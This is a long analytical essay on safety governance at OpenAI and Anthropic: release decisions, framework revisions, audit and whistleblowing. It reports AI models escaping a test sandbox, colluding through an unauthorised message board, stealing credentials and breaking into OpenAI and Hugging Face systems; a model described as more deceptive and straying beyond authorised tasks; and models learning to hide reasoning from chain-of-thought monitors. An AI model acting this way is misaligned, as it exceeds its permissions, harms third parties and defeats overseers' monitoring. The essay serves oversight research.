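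Kolter told O'Brien that the 2025 terms largely confirmed powers the committee already had. It could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but Kolter would not say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. The public found out only because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. At the trial, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times, it had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He reported no pushback.

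Kolter's testimony in court that the committee has delayed releases is good evidence that it does something. But Not For Private Gain notes that nobody outside knows when or why the committee used its powers. A delay could be a two-day wait for a missing test result or a three-month halt over a dangerous capability. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

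The committee's resources are a bigger worry than its legal powers. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. If it has no such staff, the members depend for nearly all their evidence on the people whose work they review. They can halt a release, but they have little chance of finding a problem that is missing from the papers they are given.

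### A release decision at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, is built around Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and the riskiest ones it uses internally. Anthropic's own experts assess the dangers and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans for training and release can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have made it.

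If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis rather than wait for its next report. Sharma found in Anthropic's filing for its share sale that a specialist team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay, restrict or withhold the model. A safety and risk committee of the board helps with oversight.

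A model might help people plan attacks when a competitor's model already gives them much the same help. Anthropic could then argue that the danger is high but that its own release would add little to it. If this argument plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the officer cannot approve the Risk Report alone, and the board and the trust must approve it in advance.

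It is sensible to require more approval here, because every company can make the same argument about the others. But somebody has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and the policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret its terms. The trustees could dispute that judgement when they received the report, but management would already have made its decision. The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer, who is a member of staff.

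| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | Staff, sometimes with outside experts | Staff, sometimes with outside experts |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appoints | Colleagues who review the draft, usually with trusted outsiders |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The board; the trust must also approve if the case rests largely on competitors' risks |

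On paper, OpenAI has the stronger power to stop a single release, since its committee can halt one without majority support from the company's board. Anthropic's trust has more power over who sits on the board but less over any particular model.

### Two stops by management

The best-known decisions to stop a model in 2026 seem to have come from management. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

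This is the strongest case yet for the claim that structure can secure good conduct. Despite fierce competition, OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results, before any customer had used it. It never released the model, although a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But leadership already had the power to shelve the model and did not have to be overruled, so the case does not show what would have happened if the chief executive had wanted to release it anyway.

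Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The aim was to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. No incident prompted the delay, according to Amodei's essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

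The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), it modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and what researchers learn during a delay can improve the later training run. Both assessments can be right, because six weeks may be a large sacrifice for a company and still barely change when dangerous systems arrive. The main benefit would then come from whatever Anthropic did with the time, such as making its weights harder to steal.

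No written rule appears to have forced the delay. Anthropic set a higher standard, judged that it did not yet meet it, and chose how long to wait. Without a binding rule, a chief executive who orders a delay can also end it at will. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had objected to such ad hoc decisions in September, when companies were already temporarily changing pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead.

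### How easily the rules change

Anthropic once had a rule of the kind Adler wants. Its first policy, from 2023, set capability levels and the protections each would require. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the policy's central promise, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The company removed that promise in February 2026.

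Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. The other two reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and safety requirements that a single company might be unable to meet. As an example of the latter, Anthropic cited protection against theft by the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report had described as "currently not possible".

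Anthropic also cited "heightened competition", along with weak regulation, in a statement that Firstpost reported. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that a board member defended the more flexible approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

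The image is apt, but it also counts against the company. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. A promise to pause likewise matters only when pausing has become expensive, so it does little to bind the company if the company can drop it as that moment approaches.

Anthropic's best reply is that it changed the policy openly and before reaching the higher levels. It could have kept the promise and defined those levels so loosely that it would always comply, which would have been harder to notice. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, has not yet arisen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz nevertheless reported that many close observers saw the revision as a broken commitment. Many of them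 now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business. The November delay is some evidence against that prediction, but weaker evidence if the AI Futures Project's estimate is right.

The old policy did change Anthropic's behaviour while it lasted. By the company's account, it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply, and activated that level of protection in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Within months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks. So the commitment seems to have worked while the cost of compliance was reasonable, and Anthropic rewrote it when it expected that to change.

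The remaining promise depends on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. But the second condition will rarely hold if, as Amodei says, the leading companies are only a few months apart. In other cases, Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" pausing.

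OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm the facts, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. This last condition limits how far standards can fall, but the exception still lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards.

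OpenAI and Anthropic can each revise their frameworks without an outsider's permission. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the revisions are probably harmless. Anthropic records every change in a public log, so outsiders can see when it weakens a commitment, but the log doesn't prevent it from doing so.

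A company can also keep its written commitments unchanged but interpret them generously. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI classed a model called Astra as Critical in 2026 without having updated the framework to do so, and planned to release it soon. OpenAI had paused some of its training, promised to update the framework and listed protections for the model, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Under the framework, OpenAI's own leadership decides whether a list drawn up during an emergency counts as specifying adequate safeguards.

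A company can also reorganise its safety staff without changing its written rules. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), it is undisputed that separate leaders are now responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says that they and the leader for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. This could put better specialists in charge of each risk, but it could also leave fewer people whose job is to notice when two moderate risks combine into a serious one. OpenAI did not have to revise its framework to make the change, because the framework assigns the review of test results to the Safety Advisory Group but lets the company decide how to organise the people who produce them.

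The law gives companies' written commitments some force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. But both companies have written separate documents for legal purposes, and OpenAI's, from May 2026, is narrower than its Preparedness Framework. The companies' most demanding promises are therefore mostly voluntary.

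### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who work on AI risk management at SaferAI, examined the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted each one, and scored every company on all of them. They recorded the supporting passages and their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

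Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. It was 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
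| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can improve without a scientific breakthrough. They could appoint a senior risk officer or bring in internal auditors immediately, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

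The study measured only whether a company had written a commitment down, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it, so a careful company that writes little would score badly. Scoring also involves judgement, and the standard comes from industries with decades of accidents behind them, which makes it demanding for a young industry. Anthropic's top score is for the policy that still contained the promise to pause. The vagueness still matters, because nobody can show that a company has broken a framework that doesn't commit it to anything definite. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account.

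### A person, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a shorter test in October 2026. They ask every developer who in the company can say no, and accept only answers that contain four things.

- A person with defined authority who owns the decision and can explain it afterwards. A committee or a job title is not enough.
- The date on which the arrangement took effect, or will.
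- A number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions people challenged and how many changed as a result.
- A stop that somebody has used, or has tested under independent observation. Failing that, the company should admit that neither has happened.

OpenAI's committee does fairly well. Its chair is publicly known, and the agreements that secure its powers date from October 2025. A lawsuit revealed that it has formally requested delays twice, but this number is hard to interpret without the total number of reviews. Anthropic's policy has a clear date, and the chief executive, who shares the final decision, is a public figure. But the policy does not require the company to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. The company has shown that it can delay a training run, but management itself chose the November delay, so it is weak evidence of whether the board or the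 trust could impose one.

The test is useful because a company cannot pass it by publishing a statement of values, but it covers less well what happens after somebody says no. Sharma adds that a company should decide in advance what happens to managers who bypass a safeguard. It should also know before a launch whether it could afford a 90-day delay. Even an official with undisputed authority to stop a model may hesitate if stopping it would cause a financial crisis.

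### Why few vetoes prove little

A safety committee can't be judged by its number of vetoes alone, because that number depends on how many faulty proposals reach the committee as well as on how many it blocks. Managers who expect a strict committee to reject a faulty model will fix the model first, while managers who expect a weak committee to approve it have less reason to. The illustrative figures below show how two very different committees can issue the same number of vetoes.

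| | Strong committee | Weak committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases proposed | 50 | 50 |
| Proposals with a serious fault | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of blocking a faulty proposal | 100% | 10% |
| Expected vetoes | 1 | 1 |
| Expected faulty releases | 0 | 9 |

Vetoes alone are not enough to tell these committees apart. Even a high number would be inconclusive because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, frequent stops can be a sign of vigilance or of poor work earlier in the process.

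A committee may also avoid its strongest power because using it would do too much damage. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the most drastic one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. OpenAI's board did use its most drastic power the same year, by dismissing Altman, and nearly lost the company's staff. Directors who remember that may prefer to ask for more data rather than use such a power.

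For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to order a stop. In the example, the strong committee's influence lies mainly in the faulty proposals that managers repaired or abandoned, and a record of challenges could capture some of that. By this standard, the most informative part of Kolter's testimony is the remark that the committee's questions delayed a model many other times. However, managers who know that changes are being counted can distort the measure by proposing an early release date that they expect to give up.

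A drill would give more direct evidence. An independent observer could slip a fake, alarming test result into a committee's papers, then see whether the members noticed it and ordered a halt, and how long the engineers took to obey. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it gave safety drills a lower priority and turned to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming can show whether a safeguard holds, but not whether a committee would halt a release if that safeguard failed.

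## Detecting a failure inside the company and passing it upward

A safety committee can halt a model only if it hears that something is wrong. The warning usually starts several levels below the directors, with an automated alert or an engineer who notices something odd in the record of a model's actions. An on-call responder decides whether it matters. If the responder thinks it does, whoever leads the response decides how serious it is, and a senior manager decides whether to tell the chief executive or the board. Any of these people can decide not to pass the warning on, and most of the time they are right.

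Suppose a company carries out 50,000 test runs, and in five of them the model does something dangerous. A monitoring program flags 90% of the dangerous runs and only 1% of the harmless ones. Responders then receive about 500 false alarms and four or five real ones, so someone who dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time. Any search for rare events has this problem. Responders learn from experience that an alert is probably false, which makes it harder for them to recognise a real one.

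### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The chronology below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

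| Date | What happened | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which responders trace to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | The responders and on-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the affected service offline | Leaders of the response, who do not grasp that agents have been working together |
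| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | The same leaders, with the same gap |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | The public, but OpenAI does not connect it with its own tests |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests | Responders, who see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and informs Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | The public |

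By the end of June, two groups inside OpenAI had seen agents communicating through a channel they had not been given. The leaders who handled the July outage knew less than either group. They treated it as a security fault, so they repaired the service, withdrew the credentials that agents had obtained and reported a flaw to the software's maker. These steps were sensible but did not explain why the models were cooperating outside the limits of their tasks. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after opening the incident.

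How a company classifies a problem affects who hears about it. A security team will look for the vulnerability and close it, while alignment researchers will ask what the models have learned to do and whether the models would look for another. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

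The second round was much larger than anything staff had noticed in May. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident*, an independent investigation. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI's own monitoring did raise the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI could link the two cases only when the companies compared their findings and discovered that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

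Responders also took about five and a half hours to begin shutting down the tests, from the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July until 17:37. According to OpenAI's log, the agents made some of their deepest intrusions into the company's own systems during that time.

### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had a suitable tool, chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one AI model reads the reasoning that another writes down as it works and flags signs of misconduct. Before the incident, OpenAI used such monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but they "did not run" on the tests that led to the break-in.

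OpenAI had also deliberately switched off the safeguards that protect its public products. The tests were meant to measure everything the models could do, and testers cannot learn much about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. That is a reason to remove safeguards that block or steer a model, but not to go without a monitor that alerts a human, because such a monitor does not affect the measurement. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests.

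According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident, and a failure is easier to catch after seeing it once. Staff also had much earlier warnings. The team in May saw the behaviour about six weeks before the break-in, and the responders in June saw it two weeks before. An extra alert would have helped only if staff had treated it differently from the one on 27 June.

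### Where OpenAI and its critics disagree

OpenAI and its critics disagree about how much OpenAI's staff could have been expected to see. They mostly agree about the dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* took its list of missed warnings directly from the technical report.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in a shorter post the same day it wrote that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI conceded that staff already had enough information to act.

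The technical report also attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of events, including impossible test tasks and models that kept attempting them. Not For Private Gain argues that the published details strongly suggest the hack was "foreseeable and avoidable", citing the decision of 27 June, the quick restart in July, and an OpenAI employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The critics' case is strong for the period after 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had compromised one of its services and restarted the same kind of test anyway, but weaker for late May, when a single team had seen something new and ambiguous.

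Critics also stress that the behaviour began in training. OODA Loop's *What Happened* points out that the models set up their message board then, "without the excuse" that they were taking a hacking test. OpenAI's timeline confirms this and places the first message in a training run on 12 May. This matters for judging the staff, because an alert about hacking can look like a sign that a hacking test is going to plan, but the same behaviour has no innocent explanation in ordinary training.

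According to *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), some of the history came out only later, when independent researchers found that OpenAI agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, in May.

The largest gap in OpenAI's account is its employees' reasoning. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review, complained that the technical report contained essentially none of it. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell why the on-call staff let the test continue. The remedy would differ depending on whether they thought the test was harmless, lacked the authority to stop it, or expected trouble if they did.

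It is also not public whether the directors were warned. An OpenAI spokesperson said in July that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). But Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the models. If nobody had, the committee's power to halt a release was of no use in June, when it could have asked for a pause.

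### Challenger and the gradual acceptance of warnings

The best-known study of missed warnings concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to these seals since 1981, although the design allowed for none. They analysed the damage, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and from then on accepted that amount of damage. When worse damage appeared, they did the same. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision looked reasonable beside the previous one, so nobody had to break a rule or conceal a known danger.

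Events at OpenAI only partly resemble this. Staff saw warning signs in May, June and July, and the tests went on each time. The employee's remark about related incidents also sounds as if it came from someone who had got used to them. But NASA's engineers knew about the earlier damage and reasoned from it, whereas the leaders of OpenAI's response in July did not understand what colleagues had seen in May, so they could not have gradually come to accept it.

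Vaughan's concept of "structural secrecy" fits better. It describes how organisations keep people ignorant without anyone hiding anything. Specialist groups each know their own part, and reports lose detail as they move up. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA officials, and the most senior people responsible for the launch never heard of the objection.

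Vaughan could reconstruct all this because a presidential commission had questioned the participants under oath and published their testimony. No comparable record exists for the decision of 27 June.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices doesn't solve the problem, because they too can interact with other parts in unexpected ways.

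OpenAI's explanation reads almost like one of Perrow's examples, because several conditions that were harmless alone combined into something nobody had planned for. Thousands of agents that can learn from each other are about as complex, in Perrow's sense, as a system can be. But they were much less tightly coupled than a nuclear reactor, at least to begin with. Reactor operators may have minutes to respond and cannot simply switch off the heat. OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in at Hugging Face, and could have paused the tests safely at any point. Perrow's theory therefore explains why nobody predicted the incident, but it does little to excuse OpenAI for not stopping it.

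Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley replied to Perrow by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their members treat small anomalies as possible signs of a larger fault, and in an emergency they let whoever knows most make the decision, whatever their rank. On the carrier Carl Vinson, a seaman reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The officers sent all airborne aircraft to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and the next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony.

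OpenAI has borrowed some of this for its new rules. It is defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the test carried on because staff saw no need to stop it. The alert was genuine, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test.

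The same reversal of the burden of proof matters in the Challenger case. The engineers who opposed the launch felt they had to prove it was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. If the evidence is incomplete, the decision often depends on which side has to prove its case.

A rule that favours stopping can make sense even if most alerts are false. If a needless pause costs $100,000 and an ignored break-in costs $50 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that an alert is real exceeds 0.2%. In the example with 50,000 test runs, about 0.9% of alerts were real, so the company should have paused for every one of them. A fixed rule takes this decision away from the responder, who might otherwise hesitate because colleagues will complain about a needless pause the same day, while other people bear most of the cost of a break-in.

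A restart needs similar discipline. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident, in which agents under test acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them, including real-time monitoring. AISI reported the incident in August and resumed most testing only around the end of September. Its response shows that an organisation can set the conditions for a restart before the pressure to resume builds up, though the comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since AISI has no product to ship and had the Hugging Face case as a warning.

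Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental detonation and so seemed likely to support the Berkeley group's theory. In the records he found a long series of near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway after learning of the mistake.

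Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained these records better, partly because of how organisations learn. After a near miss, the people who write the report often have an interest in blaming a junior operator or a piece of equipment, and secrecy keeps others from correcting the report. Sagan also warned that extra safeguards can make people careless, because each assumes another will catch the fault. Both problems could weaken OpenAI's reforms. Staff who see a new monitor on every test may watch less closely, and a company that has paused for 500 false alarms will be tempted to raise the threshold.

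The Berkeley researchers would answer that somebody intervened and kept the near misses from becoming accidents. Frontier developers may struggle to reach that standard because their staff get much less practice with any one system. A carrier's crew launches and lands similar aircraft thousands of times, while AI companies introduce a more capable model every few months.

### What the law requires of directors

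In the United States, Delaware's Court of Chancery established in the 1996 *Caremark* case that directors have a duty of oversight. According to lawyers' summaries on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, directors can be liable under this duty if they fail to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore the problems reported through it.

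The law requires only good faith from directors, which is a low standard. An honest attempt to set up a reporting system will usually satisfy the court, even if the system is clumsy and misses a disaster. Directors do not have to prevent harm or choose the best available system. For years, judges dismissed nearly all such claims before trial.

In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court strengthened the duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The court allowed the shareholders' claim to proceed because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor risks central to the business, which for an ice cream maker include food safety.

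Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. A complaint against Boeing's directors alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed the case to proceed on both grounds, and the parties later settled for $237.5 million. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court held that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas, which includes passing serious warnings up.

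In these rulings, the courts decided only that the claims were strong enough to continue. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first of its kind against a public company's directors to do so, and the parties settled on the second day.

OpenAI's directors would probably have a good defence. The company has a safety and security committee, so a shareholder could hardly claim that the directors had made no attempt at oversight. To win on the other ground, a shareholder would have to show that the directors knew of the warnings and ignored them. If the 27 June alert went no further than the on-call staff, the directors did not know of it. Directors can therefore face less risk of liability when a warning gets lost than when it reaches them, although *Marchand* limits how far they can benefit from never asking.

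Once OpenAI's directors have read an account of the failure, they can no longer say that they had no reason to expect agents to escape a test, or that escalation seemed to work. If a similar incident followed and they had not checked whether the new rules were in use, it would be easier to claim that they had acted in bad faith. A report to the board therefore has some legal force even if the board does not act on it immediately.

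### What internal audit would add

Directors need a way to find out whether the reporting system works before a disaster happens. In most large companies, this is the job of internal audit, a department that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of audit, and the incident at OpenAI suggests a question for each.

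| Level | What auditors check | How quickly the findings go out of date | A question for OpenAI in spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Dangerous abilities and the reliability of filters | Quickly | Does training reward models for getting round restrictions? |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Which tests run without monitors? |
| Governance | Who decides, how warnings move up, who can override whom | Slowest | If one team sees an agent break its limits, who else hears of it? |

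Outside checks concentrate on models, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that they extend to the wider organisation. Yet the failures of May and June mainly involved systems and governance. An auditor without any special knowledge of AI could have found the gap by comparing a list of all tests with a list of all monitors. The auditor could also have sent a mock warning through the company and measured how long it took to arrive.

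Auditors also look for controls that have stopped fitting their purpose without anyone noticing. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach, founder of an institute that studies decisions shared between people and AI, writes that a company can have all its approvals in order while the system has taken on a different role from the one it approved. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environment, but the models it later put inside were capable enough to find weaknesses that nobody knew about, so the earlier approval had lost much of its value.

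OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems to have no staff of its own. Auditors who answer to the board would also give it a source of evidence that managers do not control. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have agreed to make somebody responsible for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or a similar body, but the code lets them choose who does the checking.

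Internal audit still does not give prompt warning of failures. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so about three would be released between yearly audits. More frequent audits would take up more of the safety teams' time. Letting auditors read sensitive code and logs gives better assurance but increases the risk of leaks. In-house auditors reduce that risk, but they work for the company they are checking, often under founders who are used to getting their way.

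### Reasoning that is harder to observe

OpenAI's main technical remedy, chain-of-thought monitoring, depends on models continuing to write down what they are thinking. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts to describe how monitorability could decline as AI develops.

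By December, the decline had shown up in tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models observable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to.

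OpenAI's own tests support this. In its safety documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company acknowledges that the model's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

The monitors are still of some use for now, despite these findings. Even if a model can solve a hard problem silently, planning a break-in over several days still seems to require a lot of writing. The models also struggled to keep leaving things out when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions, so nobody knows how often it happens in normal use. In July 2026 the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which is why OpenAI could conclude afterwards that a monitor would have caught them. If later models write down less, responders will have to rely more on alerts about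 network activity, like the one that on-call staff investigated and set aside on 27 June.

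## Employees who report problems

If models write down less of their reasoning, companies will depend more on employees who notice something odd and are willing to say so. Employees run the tests, read the raw logs and hear managers decide to cut a test short, while a director may see only a summary weeks later. Representative Lori Trahan says in Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) that employees tend to learn of a company's failures before anyone else does.

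Being the first to know about a problem is of little use if the employee stays silent, and employees often have good personal reasons to do so. Suppose an engineer thinks a test is unsafe, and sees a 10% chance that managers will act on a warning and a 5% chance that the company will fire the engineer, who would then lose $2 million in shares. The expected cost of speaking is $100,000, so it makes sense only if fixing the test is worth at least $1 million to the engineer personally. That threshold would fall to $200,000 if either managers acted on half of all warnings or the risk of dismissal fell to 1%.

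The figures are invented, and few people do such sums, but the example suggests that a company can get more warnings by acting on the ones it receives, as well as by protecting the people who give them. It also shows why silence is so common, since people who give warnings risk harm to themselves for the benefit of mostly strangers. If ten colleagues have seen the same log, each can hope that another will report the problem.

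### Exit and voice

An employee who is unhappy with the company's conduct can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving an organisation ("exit") with trying to change it from within ("voice"). A complaint carries more weight if the person making it might leave, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most go first and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty delays their departure, which gives them more time to push for change.

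AI researchers can leave their jobs fairly easily because competitors want to hire them. Some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and OpenAI then had fewer people likely to object. If cautious staff keep moving to the companies they trust most, the least careful company will have the fewest internal critics.

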